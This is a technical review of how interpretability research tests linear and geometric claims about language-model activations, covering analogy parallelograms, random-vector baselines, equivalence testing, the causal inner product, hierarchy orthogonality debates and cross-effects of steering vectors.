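Some equalities hold by arithmetic, so they cannot test a hypothesis. If an experimenter computes each step around the loop from "man" to "king" to "queen" to "woman" and back to "man" from the words' own positions, the steps always add up to zero. The sum becomes a test only if one of the steps comes from somewhere else, for instance if the experimenter uses the step from "man" to "woman" in place of the step from "king" to "queen".

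Other guarantees come from how a language model uses its activations. The output layer is linear, and attention heads also pass information on through linear maps. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that this forces features into fixed subspaces. If a linear map computes a feature's value from an activation h as w·h, any two texts with the same value must have the same w·h, so the difference between their activations is orthogonal to w. The same direction w therefore gives the feature's value in every context.

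The proof assumes that the network reads the feature linearly, so it cannot show that any particular feature is linear. But it implies that, for features read this way, finding a common reading direction is not a test. Checking whether the steps are equal is still a test. With "queen" at (2, 7), the first coordinate is 0 for both male words and 2 for both female words, but the two male-to-female steps are 63° apart.

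Saurez and colleagues trained a small network to divide numbers modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with a non-linear one. In some runs the network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In other runs the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the probe succeeded. A linear output layer would have ruled out the first kind of solution, because it could not have read the answers from those activations.

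They also derive a much riskier prediction: the activation for a word such as "France" should point in the same direction as the France feature in texts that never mention the name, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". They checked this without fitting anything, by comparing the activation for each name with the average activation on such descriptions. In 91.5% of the attention heads of one model, country names were on average closer to descriptions of their own country than to descriptions of others. This supports a shared direction, but it only shows that one similarity is greater than another, which is the kind of prediction Meehl thought too easy in psychology. The theorem predicts that the directions are the same. That is hard to believe, since the activation for "France" must also carry other information, such as that France is a country. Saurez and colleagues themselves subtract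 what the activations for country names have in common before using them to classify texts.

A model's outputs can also establish an equality before anyone examines its activations. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) works out which linear properties two models must share if they assign the same next-token probabilities after every text. Suppose that the two models' activations have the same dimension, and that in one model the final activations and the differences between the tokens' stored vectors each span the whole space. Then the final activations of one model are M times those of the other for some invertible matrix M, and the differences between stored vectors are M⁻ᵀ times the other's. These are the same rules that displacements and probes follow. Steps that are parallel in one model are therefore parallel in the other, but perpendicular steps need not stay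 perpendicular.

For the stored vectors, Marconato and colleagues show exactly what parallel steps amount to. In the part of the space that affects the output, the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman" if and only if, after every text,

> log(P(queen)/P(king)) = β log(P(woman)/P(man))

for some fixed non-zero number β. If β is 1, a text that makes "queen" three times as probable as "king" also makes "woman" three times as probable as "man". An experimenter can check this from the probabilities alone. And if human writing has this regularity, every model that predicts it perfectly will have these parallel steps, whatever goes on in its earlier layers. A pass is therefore evidence about what the model has learned of the language and says little about how it is organised inside.

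The "all or none" of the title refers to a more complex property, in which appending a question such as "Is the text written in English?" changes the relevant part of the final activation linearly. Under certain conditions, either every model with a given output distribution has this property or none does. Without the assumption that the vectors span the whole space, parallelism is less certain, because the components that do not affect the output can differ in any way. Published pictures of activations often show parallel steps even when those components have not been removed. Marconato and colleagues infer that the choice of dimension, the architecture or the training algorithm favours models with this parallelism. Parallelism in the full space is therefore more informative to test, since matching outputs do not guarantee it.

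### What random vectors would do

Researchers often expect unrelated concepts to have perpendicular vectors. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two vectors are nearly perpendicular.

To see why, take two independent random vectors u and v of length 1 in d dimensions, with every direction equally likely. Rotate the coordinates so that v = (1, 0, …, 0). The cosine between them is then u₁, the first coordinate of u. Its average is 0, because u and −u are equally likely. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so the average of u₁² is 1/d. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore

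> 1/√d, which is 1/64 ≈ 0.016 for d = 4,096.

That is a typical deviation of 0.9° from a right angle. For 384 dimensions, *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) gives 0.051, or about 2.9°. Even among a thousand random directions in 4,096 dimensions, which form about half a million pairs, the largest cosine, ignoring sign, is usually below 0.08. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, notes that language models seem to store certain concepts in almost orthogonal directions, but randomly chosen directions would be almost orthogonal too.

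Suppose an experimenter predicts that two vectors are at right angles and accepts any cosine between −0.05 and 0.05. Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions pass this test 99.9% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds on the hypothesis by at most 1.001. Random vectors are far less likely to satisfy a prediction that two steps are parallel, since even a cosine of 0.5 would be 32 standard deviations from chance.

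The right chance value depends on how the experimenter constructs the vectors. If a, b and c are independent random vectors of equal length, a and b have a cosine near 0, but a − c and b − c have a cosine near 0.5 because they share c. Concept vectors made by subtracting the same set of comparison texts can have a positive cosine for this reason. Subtracting the vectors' own average from each of them has the opposite effect. If three vectors of equal length add up to zero, expanding the square of their sum shows that their pairwise cosines average −0.5, an angle of 120°, so a right angle between two of them would be surprising.

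Real activations are not spread evenly in all directions. They often share a large common component, and *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) derives near-perpendicularity only for vectors without one. If the remaining variation is confined to 100 of the 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation of the cosine is 1/√100 = 0.1, more than six times the textbook value of 1/√4,096 ≈ 0.016. Whitening rescales the activations to have equal variance in every direction, but Golechha and others, cited by Yao and colleagues, argue that it can itself produce near-perpendicular vectors.

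A good baseline comes from the model under test. The experimenter can shuffle which texts belong to which concept, recompute the concept vectors in the same way, and record the cosines between them. Shuffling texts works the same way in any coordinate system, unlike shuffling the coordinates themselves, which Karasan examined. Testing the prediction that vectors for concepts in a hierarchy are perpendicular requires this kind of baseline.

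### Setting a tolerance and measuring noise

No trained network satisfies an equality exactly, so the experimenter needs to choose the smallest gap that would matter. A good choice is well below the gap that a rival hypothesis predicts, and too small to make a practical difference to the model's output.

The noise has to be estimated from repeated measurements. Running the same prompt again usually gives the same activations, so the repeated measurements should vary whatever the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, such as the choice of example sentences. With probabilities, there is the separate problem of telling whether this variation is harmless wording noise or a persistent incoherence.

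An equivalence test is suitable for deciding whether two quantities are equal to within a tolerance. It assumes that the gap between them is at least as large as the tolerance, and the equality passes only if the data rule this out. For a gap that could be positive or negative, the 90% confidence interval must lie entirely between minus the tolerance and plus the tolerance. If the true gap is at least as large as the tolerance, the equality then has at most a 5% chance of passing. The usual significance test is unsuitable because it assumes that the gap is zero, and sufficiently noisy data can fail to reject that assumption however large the true gap is.

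Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether the step from "man" to "woman" equals the step from "king" to "queen" in a model with 4,096-dimensional activations. Each step is about 10 units long. The experimenter decides in advance to accept a difference between the two steps of up to 20% of that length, so the squared length of the difference divided by the squared length of a step must be at most 0.04. For two unrelated steps of equal length, this ratio would be about 2.

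The experimenter estimates each step from a separate set of 64 sentences, and each sentence adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. Averaging reduces the standard deviation to 1/8 per coordinate. Over 4,096 coordinates, the error vector for each step still has a length of about √4,096/8 = 8. Two identical steps would then appear to differ by about 8√2 ≈ 11 units, which is more than the length of either step.

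Splitting the sentences in half solves this. The experimenter computes a residual r₁ from the first half of each set and another, r₂, from the second half. The errors in the two halves are independent, so on average they cancel out of the product r₁·r₂, leaving the squared length of the true residual. Divided by the squared step, this estimate has a standard error of 0.04 with 64 sentences per step and 0.01 with 256. The upper limit in the table is the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors. Only the upper limit matters, because a true squared length cannot be negative.

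| Sentences per step | Estimated ratio | Standard error | Upper limit | Significantly above zero? | Within the tolerance of 0.04? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 | no | not shown |
| 256 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 (0.037 before rounding) | yes | yes |

With 64 sentences, the ordinary test detects no difference, but the residual could be as long as 31% of the step, so the experimenter has not shown that the steps are equal. With 256 sentences, the ordinary test detects a difference, but the residual is about 14% of the step, with an upper limit of about 19%, so the equality passes.

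## Parallelograms and right angles between concept vectors

Suppose that a relation, such as male to female, is one constant displacement r. For any two pairs (a, b) and (c, d) that stand in this relation, b = a + r and d = c + r, so

> b − a = d − c,

and the four points form a parallelogram. The same reasoning covers longer loops. If country to capital, capital to adjective and adjective to country are each constant displacements, the steps from "France" to "Paris", from "Tokyo" to "Japanese" and from "Italian" to "Italy" must add up to zero, just as the three steps for a single country always do.

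### Analogies between words

Researchers first tested the parallelogram on word embeddings, which are fixed vectors, one per word, learned from which words occur near each other. In 2013 Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues answered questions such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" by computing king − man + woman and finding the nearest word. On a popular benchmark consisting mostly of geography and regular grammatical forms, good embeddings answered about 80% of the questions correctly. *Analogy-Based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations with Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced a broader test with 40 relations, and scores fell below 30%.

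Even these scores were inflated, because the standard procedure excludes the three query words from the possible answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in Evaluating Semantic Spaces Using Word Analogies*, found that without this rule the nearest word was usually one of the query words. The earlier four-word example shows how the rule can hide a failure. With "queen" at (1, 5), king − man + woman is (2, 3), which is closer to "king" (2 units) than to "queen" (2.24 units). The rule excludes "king", so "queen" becomes the answer and counts as correct, although the two steps are 63° apart. Linzen also showed that for some relations, such as singular to plural, one could ignore the first pair and answer with the nearest neighbour of the third word.

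A better test compares the steps directly. In *Analogies minus analogy test*, Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) pointed out that even mismatched steps, such as "France" to "London", point partly in the same direction, because countries as a group lie apart from capitals. They separately measured whether correctly matched pairs are more regular than mismatched ones, and concluded that several popular embeddings contain such regularities, despite the flaws of the standard test.

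### Parallel steps in language models

Park and colleagues tested the stored output vectors γ(y) of the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-2. They used word pairs for 27 concepts, 22 from the broad analogy test and the other five about translation or word frequency. For each pair, they averaged the steps of all the other pairs for the same concept and measured how far the pair's own step went in the direction of that average. For 26 of the concepts, the steps went substantially further in that direction than steps between random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part.

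Leaving each pair out of its own average prevents it from inflating its own score, but random word pairs are a weak baseline. Even a step from "cat" to "dogs", which also changes the animal, would point partly in the plural direction. The result supports a common direction for most of these concepts, which is all that Park and colleagues' definition requires, but it does not show how much of each step lies outside that direction.

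Concept vectors computed from whole texts come much less close to forming parallelograms. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, took 21 pairs of mathematical structures whose definitions differ by one requirement. For example, requiring every element to have an inverse turns a monoid into a group and a semiring into a ring. In each pair, the step is the vector from one structure to the other. Across four language models, the mean cosine between steps was 0.03 to 0.06 when they added the same requirement and 0.005 to 0.014 when they added different ones. For two steps of equal length with cosine ρ, the squared residual between them divided by the squared step length is 2(1 − ρ). This ratio is 0 for a parallelogram, 2 for perpendicular steps, and about 1.9 for steps that add the same requirement.

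Sampling noise lowers these cosines. The split-half reliability of the concept vectors is about 0.70, and the difference between two similar vectors is noisier than either vector. A rough calculation suggests that noise could shrink a cosine by a factor of two or three, which is far too little to reduce a cosine of 1 to 0.05. Simple word counts from the same texts also gave a mean cosine of 0.17, so the texts contained a regularity that the concept vectors mostly lacked.

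### The causal inner product

We can test whether steps are parallel in any coordinates, but testing for right angles requires choosing an inner product, the operation that defines lengths and angles. Park and colleagues based theirs on causally separable concepts, which can vary independently because every combination of their values makes sense. Sex and language are separable, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show. The contrasts "English versus French" and "English versus Russian" are not, because a word cannot be both French and Russian.

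Let u be a displacement of the final activation that changes the sex of the next word but not its language. Adding u changes the logarithm of the odds of "roi" against "king" by

> u · (γ(roi) − γ(king)).

This must be zero. So far, the equation relates a displacement of the activation to a difference between stored vectors. It does not imply that the stored steps for sex and language are perpendicular. Park and colleagues define a causal inner product as one that makes them perpendicular. That definition alone does not make the right angle a prediction, because an experimenter could choose the inner product to produce it.

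They therefore added an assumption. If we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, its score on one separable concept should tell us nothing about its score on another. This narrows the choice to a family of inner products, from which they took the simplest:

> ⟨v, w⟩ = vᵀC⁻¹w,

where C is the covariance matrix of the stored vectors over the whole vocabulary. Using it amounts to whitening the stored vectors and then taking ordinary dot products. It also removes the dependence on coordinates that Yao and colleagues criticised. If an invertible matrix A changes every stored vector γ to Aγ, then C becomes ACAᵀ, and the A's cancel from the formula.

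With this inner product, most pairs of the 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 were nearly perpendicular. The exceptions were mostly between related concepts, such as different verb forms or different pairs of languages. Random directions would also be nearly perpendicular, so the many small cosines are only weak evidence for this inner product. If it captures the natural geometry of concepts, its main directions should help to carry concepts from one language to another. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) tested this across 17 models and four language pairs and found no measurable improvement over a matched control.

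### Right angles in a hierarchy

A riskier prediction concerns pairs of concepts in which one includes the other. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) derives it from the effect a vector for "animal" should have. Adding this vector, p, to the activation should make animal words more likely without favouring "dog" over "sparrow". If g(y) is the whitened vector of the word y, adding p changes the log-odds of those two words by p·(g(dog) − g(sparrow)), so this product must be zero. Every animal word therefore has the same dot product with p. All other words share a different value, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero, and we can scale p so that the value for animal words is |p|².

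Let q be the "mammal" vector, defined in the same way. The difference q − p has one dot product with mammal words, another with words for other animals, and zero with everything else. It thus represents the choice between mammals and other animals. Adding p should not affect that choice, which under the causal inner product means

> p · (q − p) = 0.

The "mammal" vector is the "animal" vector plus a part perpendicular to it. By similar reasoning, the "animal" vector is perpendicular to the difference between the "bird" and "mammal" vectors.

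The experiment used WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings, and Gemma-2B, a Google model whose stored vectors have 2,048 dimensions. WordNet supplied 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words each in the model's vocabulary. The cosine between the parent vector and the child-minus-parent vector was close to 0, as predicted, but only with whitening. Results on the larger LLaMA-3-8B were largely similar.

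This test still involves some fitting. Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector by linear discriminant analysis, which fits a direction to separate the category's words from other words while giving the category's words nearly equal scores. The procedure does not optimise the angle, but the right angle follows from assuming that those scores are equal.

### Would random categories give the same angles?

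The sharpest criticism came from Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, first in a forum post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, and then in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2024). They remade the published plots with meaningless categories, one containing "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus", and with random, untrained output vectors. The results looked much the same as the published plots. A plot of words for joy and sadness also looked similar, though one might expect the two emotions to point in opposite directions.

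Part of their explanation is that whitening makes word vectors closer to perpendicular. If there are at least as many dimensions as words, whitening can make them exactly perpendicular, and the hierarchy equation then holds for any categories. For example, with six perpendicular word vectors of length 1, a "parent" category could contain the first three and a "child" only the first. If each category's vector is the mean of its words, the parent's is p = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0) and the child's is q = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), so p·q and p·p are both 1/3 and p·(q − p) = 0. In Gemma, this can hold only approximately, because the model has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions.

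They also pointed to the near-perpendicularity of random vectors in high dimensions, but the hierarchy test does not compare two independent vectors. It compares b with a − b, which contains b. If a and b are independent random vectors of equal length, a·b is close to 0 and |a − b| is close to √2|b|, so

> cos(a − b, b) = (a·b − |b|²) / (|a − b||b|) ≈ −1/√2 ≈ −0.71.

High dimensionality alone would therefore make the angle between b and a − b about 135°, not 90°. In a reply to the post, Kiho Park pointed out that the plot of joy and sadness had not used an estimated vector for joy. When he computed one from the critics' words, the cosine between "sadness" and "sadness minus joy" was 0.68, close to the 0.71 expected for unrelated vectors subtracted in this order.

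Kiho Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and a revised version of the paper added several. One replaces each parent with a randomly chosen category. The cosine then moves far from 0, so high dimensionality alone can't explain the original result. But this comparison is easy to pass. As calculated above, unrelated vectors give about −0.71, so a value near 0 for the true parent shows only that the child's vector contains much more of the true parent than of a random one. That could happen merely because every mammal word is also an animal word, so the mammal words helped determine both vectors.

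A second control shuffled the stored vectors among the words, which destroyed meaning but kept the overlap between categories. The right angles remained, as in the example with six words. The revised paper then estimated each category from a separate random 70% of its words, so many of the child category's words were missing from the parent category's sample.

| Vectors | All words used | Separate 70% samples |
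|---|---|---|
| Real words, true parent | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| Shuffled words, true parent | close to 0 | about −0.2 |
| Real words, random parent | far from 0 | far from 0 |

Overlap alone should produce the shuffled value. With perpendicular word vectors and a parent that has twice as many words as the child, averaging over separate 70% samples gives a cosine of −0.24. For real words the cosine stayed near 0, so mammal words left out of the "animal" estimate must score about as high on that estimate as the mammal words included in it. This is good evidence that words in a natural category share a component. The longer version of the criticism does not discuss the separate samples. Its claim that the results are trivial holds for the original plots but seems too strong for this result.

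The right angles may not reveal anything special about hierarchy. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) shows that a model of which words tend to occur together can produce the same approximately right angles. The angles may therefore reflect regularities of the language rather than a mechanism for representing inclusion.

The critics were also still worried about joy and sadness. Park and his co-authors had answered that the two concepts are causally separable, since some contexts make both words likely, so their vectors need not point in opposite directions. That defends the geometry, but most people who steer a text to be sadder also want it to be less joyful.

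### Distance without direction in mathematics

WordNet categories are lists of single words, and the right angles concern only the output layer. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues recovered many parent–child relations from earlier layers, including for multi-token names such as "Babe Ruth", but they used trained linear maps. Gangloff instead asked how much of a known hierarchy appears in ordinary concept vectors.

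Mathematics suits this question because definitions determine which concepts include others. Gangloff assembled 201 concepts: 101 structures (such as groups and metric spaces), 35 proof techniques, 24 constructions, 18 particular objects, 14 properties or operations, and 9 theorems. A language model wrote up to 90 short texts about each concept. Gangloff averaged the activations at the last token of each concept's texts, then subtracted the mean over all concepts. The structures form an inclusion graph, with an arrow from one structure to another if every instance of the first is an instance of the second. For example, every field is a ring. A structure's ancestors are the more general structures you can reach from it by following arrows.

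The main measure is the average score of texts about concept c on the vector of concept c′, divided by the average score of texts about c′ on the same vector. A value of 1 means that texts about c score as highly as texts about c′. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this ratio fell from 0.42 for ancestors three steps away to 0.34 at four steps and 0.26 at five, so the concept vectors reflect distance in the graph.

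They showed no clear sign of inclusion. An ancestor should have a higher ratio than an unrelated structure at the same distance. Across four models and three layers of each, it did in 49% to 55% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. The ratio should also be higher from a structure to its ancestor than in the opposite direction, since a text about fields is also about rings but not the reverse. This held for 54% to 59% of 520 pairs. Every confidence interval included 50%, but the intervals were wide. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the interval for the direction test ran from 47% to 65%, so a modest effect of direction remains possible.

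Cosines could not have distinguished "every field is a ring" from "every ring is a field", because cos(v, w) = cos(w, v). The ratio is not symmetric, but nearly so. Its numerator is the dot product of the two concept vectors in either order, and its denominator is roughly the squared length of the vector that the texts are scored on. When the dot product is positive, the ratio towards the ancestor is higher exactly when the ancestor has the shorter vector, so the test of direction in effect compared the vectors' lengths.

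Park and colleagues' geometry passes that test automatically. If "animal" is (2, 0) and "mammal" is (2, 1), their cosine is 0.89 in either order, but "mammal" is longer. By Pythagoras' theorem, a child vector is longer than its parent whenever it equals the parent plus a perpendicular part. Subtracting "animal" from "mammal" leaves (0, 1), which is perpendicular to "animal" but not to "mammal".

The mathematical concept vectors do not have this geometry, which would make the ratio 1 for every ancestor. The mean ratio was 0.72 to 0.85 for a parent and 0.52 to 0.59 for an ancestor two steps away. When Gangloff also applied Park and colleagues' whitening and discriminant analysis to 32 of the structures, a parent and its child were almost as unrelated as two random concepts. The cosine between the parent vector and the child-minus-parent vector was −0.67 to −0.68, compared with −0.70 for unrelated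 concepts and −0.71 for independent random vectors.

This does not contradict the WordNet result. The list of animal words includes the words for mammals, but the texts about rings did not include the texts about fields, so there was no overlap to help produce a right angle. The mathematical test also needs a stronger assumption, that a text about fields resembles texts about rings as closely as those texts resemble each other. This may not hold, because a text can be about fields without dwelling on what makes a field a ring.

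Gangloff repeated each measurement with word statistics, which weight the words and word pairs in a text by how characteristic they are of it. Word statistics distinguished texts about different concepts better than activations did. They scored a text about the right concept higher than another text 98% of the time, against 72% to 79% for concept vectors in their best layers. Word statistics also reproduced the fall with distance and the absence of direction. When Gangloff removed the part of the ratios that word statistics could predict, the fall with distance disappeared, so it is not evidence that concept vectors capture more than vocabulary.

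The models may still contain the information despite the failure with direction. Gangloff trained a linear probe on statements such as "S₃ is an abelian group", each time leaving out all the statements about one structure and then testing the probe on those. This example is a near miss, because S₃, the group of rearrangements of three objects, is a group but not abelian. The probe ranked a true statement above a near miss about 85% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter model and 98% in one with 32 billion parameters. The same probe failed when given word counts.

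Differences between plain averages could also capture membership when Gangloff changed the texts being averaged. One variant used questions of the form "Is x an abelian group?" instead of texts about abelian groups, and read the activation at the name of the object x, before the structure's name appears. Subtracting the mean for objects that are not abelian groups from the mean for those that are gave a direction that ranked members above non-members 82% to 89% of the time on questions about objects left out of the averages. The usual concept vector did so 44% to 52% of the time. The failed predictions are therefore stronger evidence against the standard method of computing concept vectors than against linear features.

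### Reading a concept and writing its name

Gangloff also compared each concept vector, as a reading vector, with a writing vector for the concept's name. To find the writing vector, Gangloff measured how a small change at a middle layer alters the final activation, averaged this effect over ordinary news texts, and took the direction that most raises the score of the name's first token. For mathematical concepts, the median cosine between the reading and writing vectors was 0.02 in the smaller model and 0.01 in the larger, about the same as for unrelated directions. For 48 emotions, the mean cosine was 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.09 in the larger.

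Small cosines can still carry information. Among concepts with single-token names, the concept vector identified its own writing vector from 12 candidates for 28% to 36% of the mathematical concepts and 75% to 78% of the emotions, compared with 8% by chance. Gangloff suggests that the rate is higher for emotions because an emotion influences most of the likely next words, while the next word in a mathematical text is often a connective that has little to do with the concept.

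A nearly perpendicular concept vector can still be a good detector, as the example of "cat" and "happy" showed. Because this writing vector transforms like a probe's weights, its angle with the concept vector also depends on the choice of coordinates, but their dot product does not. The dot product gives the approximate change in the name's score when the experimenter adds a small amount of the concept vector, and that change is small for most mathematical concepts.

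## Do steering effects add up, and are they reciprocal?

Adding a steering vector to a network's activations usually changes more than the concept the vector was made for. If features are linear and later layers respond linearly, the effects of different steering vectors must satisfy several simple relations.

### What linearity predicts

Let h be the activation at the layer where the experimenter steers, and let F(h) be the activation that the network computes from it at a later layer. A reading vector w_j measures concept j there as w_j·F(h). For small changes, any smooth F acts like a matrix J, so adding a little of v_i to h changes F(h) in proportion to Jv_i. Per unit of v_i, the reading for concept j changes by

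> M_ij = w_j · Jv_i.

These numbers form the cross-effect matrix. Row i holds the effects of steering with v_i, and the diagonal entry M_ii is the effect on v_i's own concept.

| Relation | In symbols | What it needs besides linear features |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | M_ii > 0 | v_i writes what w_i reads |
| Additivity | adding v_i + v_k changes reading j by M_ij + M_kj | J stays constant over the range of the steering |
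| Proportionality | adding αv_i changes reading j by αM_ij | the same |
| Independence of context | M_ij is the same for every text | J is the same for every text |
| Reciprocity | M_ij = M_ji | a symmetric link between reading and writing vectors |

Additivity and proportionality hold in any smooth network if the dose is small enough, so testing them is informative only at doses that noticeably change behaviour. The sign relation holds if J is constant and v_i is a concept vector that covers everything the layer passes on. Jv_i is then the difference between the mean later activations on texts about the concept and on other texts, and any w_i that detects the concept gives this difference a positive reading.

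Linearity alone does not make steering effects reciprocal. We can also write M_ij as v_i·(Jᵀw_j), where Jᵀ is the transpose of J. If a single symmetric matrix G links every writing vector to its reading vector, so that Jᵀw_j = Gv_j for all j, then M_ij = v_i·Gv_j = M_ji. Conversely, if M is symmetric and the steering vectors are linearly independent, such a G exists, so testing reciprocity amounts to testing whether there is such a G.

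For example, take v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1), w₁ = (1, 0.5) and w₂ = (0, 1), and let J be the identity. Then v₁ and v₂ each raise their own reading by 1, and all effects are additive, proportional to the dose and independent of context. But M₁₂ = w₂·v₁ = 0, while M₂₁ = w₁·v₂ = 0.5. With w₁ = (1, −0.5) and w₂ = (0.5, 1), the two effects have opposite signs, M₁₂ = 0.5 and M₂₁ = −0.5, although the system is still linear.

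The equation M_ij = M_ji also depends on units, because doubling v_i doubles every entry in row i and doubling w_j doubles every entry in column j. If some choice of units makes the matrix symmetric, then M_ij and M_ji must have the same sign in all units, and any three concepts must satisfy

> M₁₂ M₂₃ M₃₁ = M₁₃ M₃₂ M₂₁,

since rescaling multiplies both sides by the same factor.

At the final layer, one kind of reciprocity is automatic. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) starts from A(λ), the logarithm of the sum of exp(λ·γ(y)) over all tokens y. Its gradient is the average stored vector of the next token, and its matrix of second derivatives, C(λ), is the covariance of the stored vectors, both under the model's current probabilities. If we measure concept j by the average of v_j·γ(y), adding a small multiple of v_i to λ changes this average in proportion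 to v_j·C(λ)v_i. Swapping i and j leaves v_j·C(λ)v_i unchanged for any two vectors, even in an untrained network, so observing this symmetry cannot test a hypothesis about the network's representations.

The same paper proposes shifting the average stored vector along a probe's weights w, rather than adding w to an activation. For a small step, this means adding C(λ)⁻¹w to the activation. The linking matrix G is then C(λ), and the effects are reciprocal by construction. Concept vectors from a middle layer have no such built-in link.

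### Pairs of behaviours with opposite effects

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured cross-effect matrices for 67 behaviours in three models: Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They computed a concept vector v_i for each behaviour i at one middle layer and added it at five strengths while the model answered 96 prompts, four times at each strength. Another language model scored every answer for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. M_ij is the average slope of the score for behaviour j against the strength of v_i. The slopes come from fitted lines, but the fitting does not push M_ij towards M_ji. Although a judge's score is not a linear function of an activation, the derivation still applies to small changes if the gradient of the expected score replaces Jᵀw_j.

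Between 33% and 50% of the effects on other behaviours were significant, and the median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. In a small control, random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

Among pairs in which both effects were significant, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The three models had 39, 95 and 53 pairs with opposite signs. A separate test confirmed all 39, 89 of the 90 with enough data, and 46 of the 53, so noise does not explain these results.

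Curvature is also an unlikely explanation. Ong and colleagues kept to steering strengths at which the text stayed coherent, and in that range a quadratic term typically explained only another 6 to 8 percentage points of the variance. The assumption of a symmetric link between reading and writing vectors fails, but the encoding can still be linear, as in the example with effects of 0.5 and −0.5.

The remaining pairs agree in sign, but that is weak evidence for even partial reciprocity. A single pattern, running from elaborate to terse answers, accounts for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. If it accounted for all the variance, every entry would be a product s_i t_j, and M_ij M_ji would equal M_ii M_jj. M_ii and M_jj are positive because Ong and colleagues steered only with vectors that had raised their own behaviour, so all pairs would automatically agree in sign. The three-concept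 equation would not help here, because a matrix of such products always satisfies it. It could, however, be used to test the structure in the released matrices that a single pattern doesn't explain.

Ong and colleagues also split each matrix into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part. The antisymmetric part made up 35% to 41% of the total squared size, compared with 0% for a reciprocal matrix and about 50% for unrelated entries. They decline to treat this as evidence, because including the diagonal lowers the percentage. The percentage also changes with the units.

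Researchers often use the cosine between two steering vectors to predict whether one will affect the other's behaviour. The cosine is the same in both directions, so when the two effects have opposite signs, it must get at least one of them wrong. It explained at most 19% of the variance for behaviours left out of the regression, and the best of several variants explained 23%.

The formula w_j·Jv_i predicts the signs of steering effects better than chance. Ong and colleagues estimated J by regressing later activations on earlier ones in unsteered text, and w_j by training a probe on the judge's scores for that text. For the 10% of effects predicted to be largest, the predicted sign was right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Both J and w_j were fitted to data, but not to the steering effects being predicted.

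Most of the remaining error came from the probes. When applied to the measured activation shifts from steering Gemma-3-4B, the probes gave predictions that had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the measured effects. Reading vectors fitted to the effects of some steering vectors reached 0.65 when predicting the effects of others. A linear reading can therefore predict much of what a new steering vector will do, but the probe that detects a behaviour in ordinary text is a poor estimate of that reading.

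### Vectors that detect a concept but suppress it

Because of that selection, the cross-effect matrices cannot test the sign relation, but the selection step did test it. A vector passed if it significantly raised its own behaviour in at least one set of prompts and never significantly lowered it in another. In the three models, the vectors for 52, 52 and 47 of the 67 behaviours passed.

Some vectors fail this test consistently. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) steered individual attention heads in three models with vectors for corrigibility, wealth-seeking, myopia, refusal and truthfulness. For each model and concept, they chose the three vectors with the strongest inverted effects and the three with the strongest normal effects, then measured all six again on new questions. One wealth-seeking vector in Qwen 2.5 14B ranked a wealth-seeking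 answer above another answer 97% of the time, but adding more of it made the model favour wealth-seeking answers less. Torop and colleagues searched for the 45 inverted vectors, so these show that inversion occurs but not how common it is.

Even a completely linear network can contain inverted vectors, because a head is only part of a layer. Suppose that texts about a concept change the outputs of two heads, and that the first change raises a later reading by 3 while the second lowers it by 1. The reading rises by 2, and both heads can detect the concept perfectly, but steering with the second head's vector lowers the reading. A direction that detects a concept in one component therefore does not necessarily write that concept.

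Torop and colleagues found that inverted vectors shift later heads as if the concept were absent. They regard this as a symptom rather than an explanation, but the average shift, measured before the model generates any text, distinguished inverted from normal vectors with 82% accuracy. Reversing the vectors that had a negative average shift improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 experiments.

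### Steering towards an answer that cannot be decoded

The steering vectors in the cases mentioned earlier from *Steerable but Not Decodable* were function vectors, meaning the mean activation on prompts that include worked examples of a task minus the mean on prompts without them. The paper compared steering with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer directly to an earlier activation and so treats J as roughly the identity.

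In 10 of the 72 combinations of 12 tasks and six models, steering worked more than 10% of the time, but the logit lens put the answer among its top ten tokens for no more than 10% of unsteered prompts at any layer. The reverse happened in three combinations. When the task was naming a country's capital, steering the base version of Llama-3.1-8B worked 88.0% of the time, while the logit lens reached only 5.6%.

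A vector can make the model produce an answer without encoding that answer. If the unsteered model already ranks Paris above other capitals after "France", a vector that raises the scores of all capitals equally can make Paris the top answer, even if Paris starts far below the top ten. In the paper, however, passing the function vectors themselves through the output layer gave top tokens that were mostly unrelated to the answers. This is evidence against treating J as the identity, but not against linear encoding.

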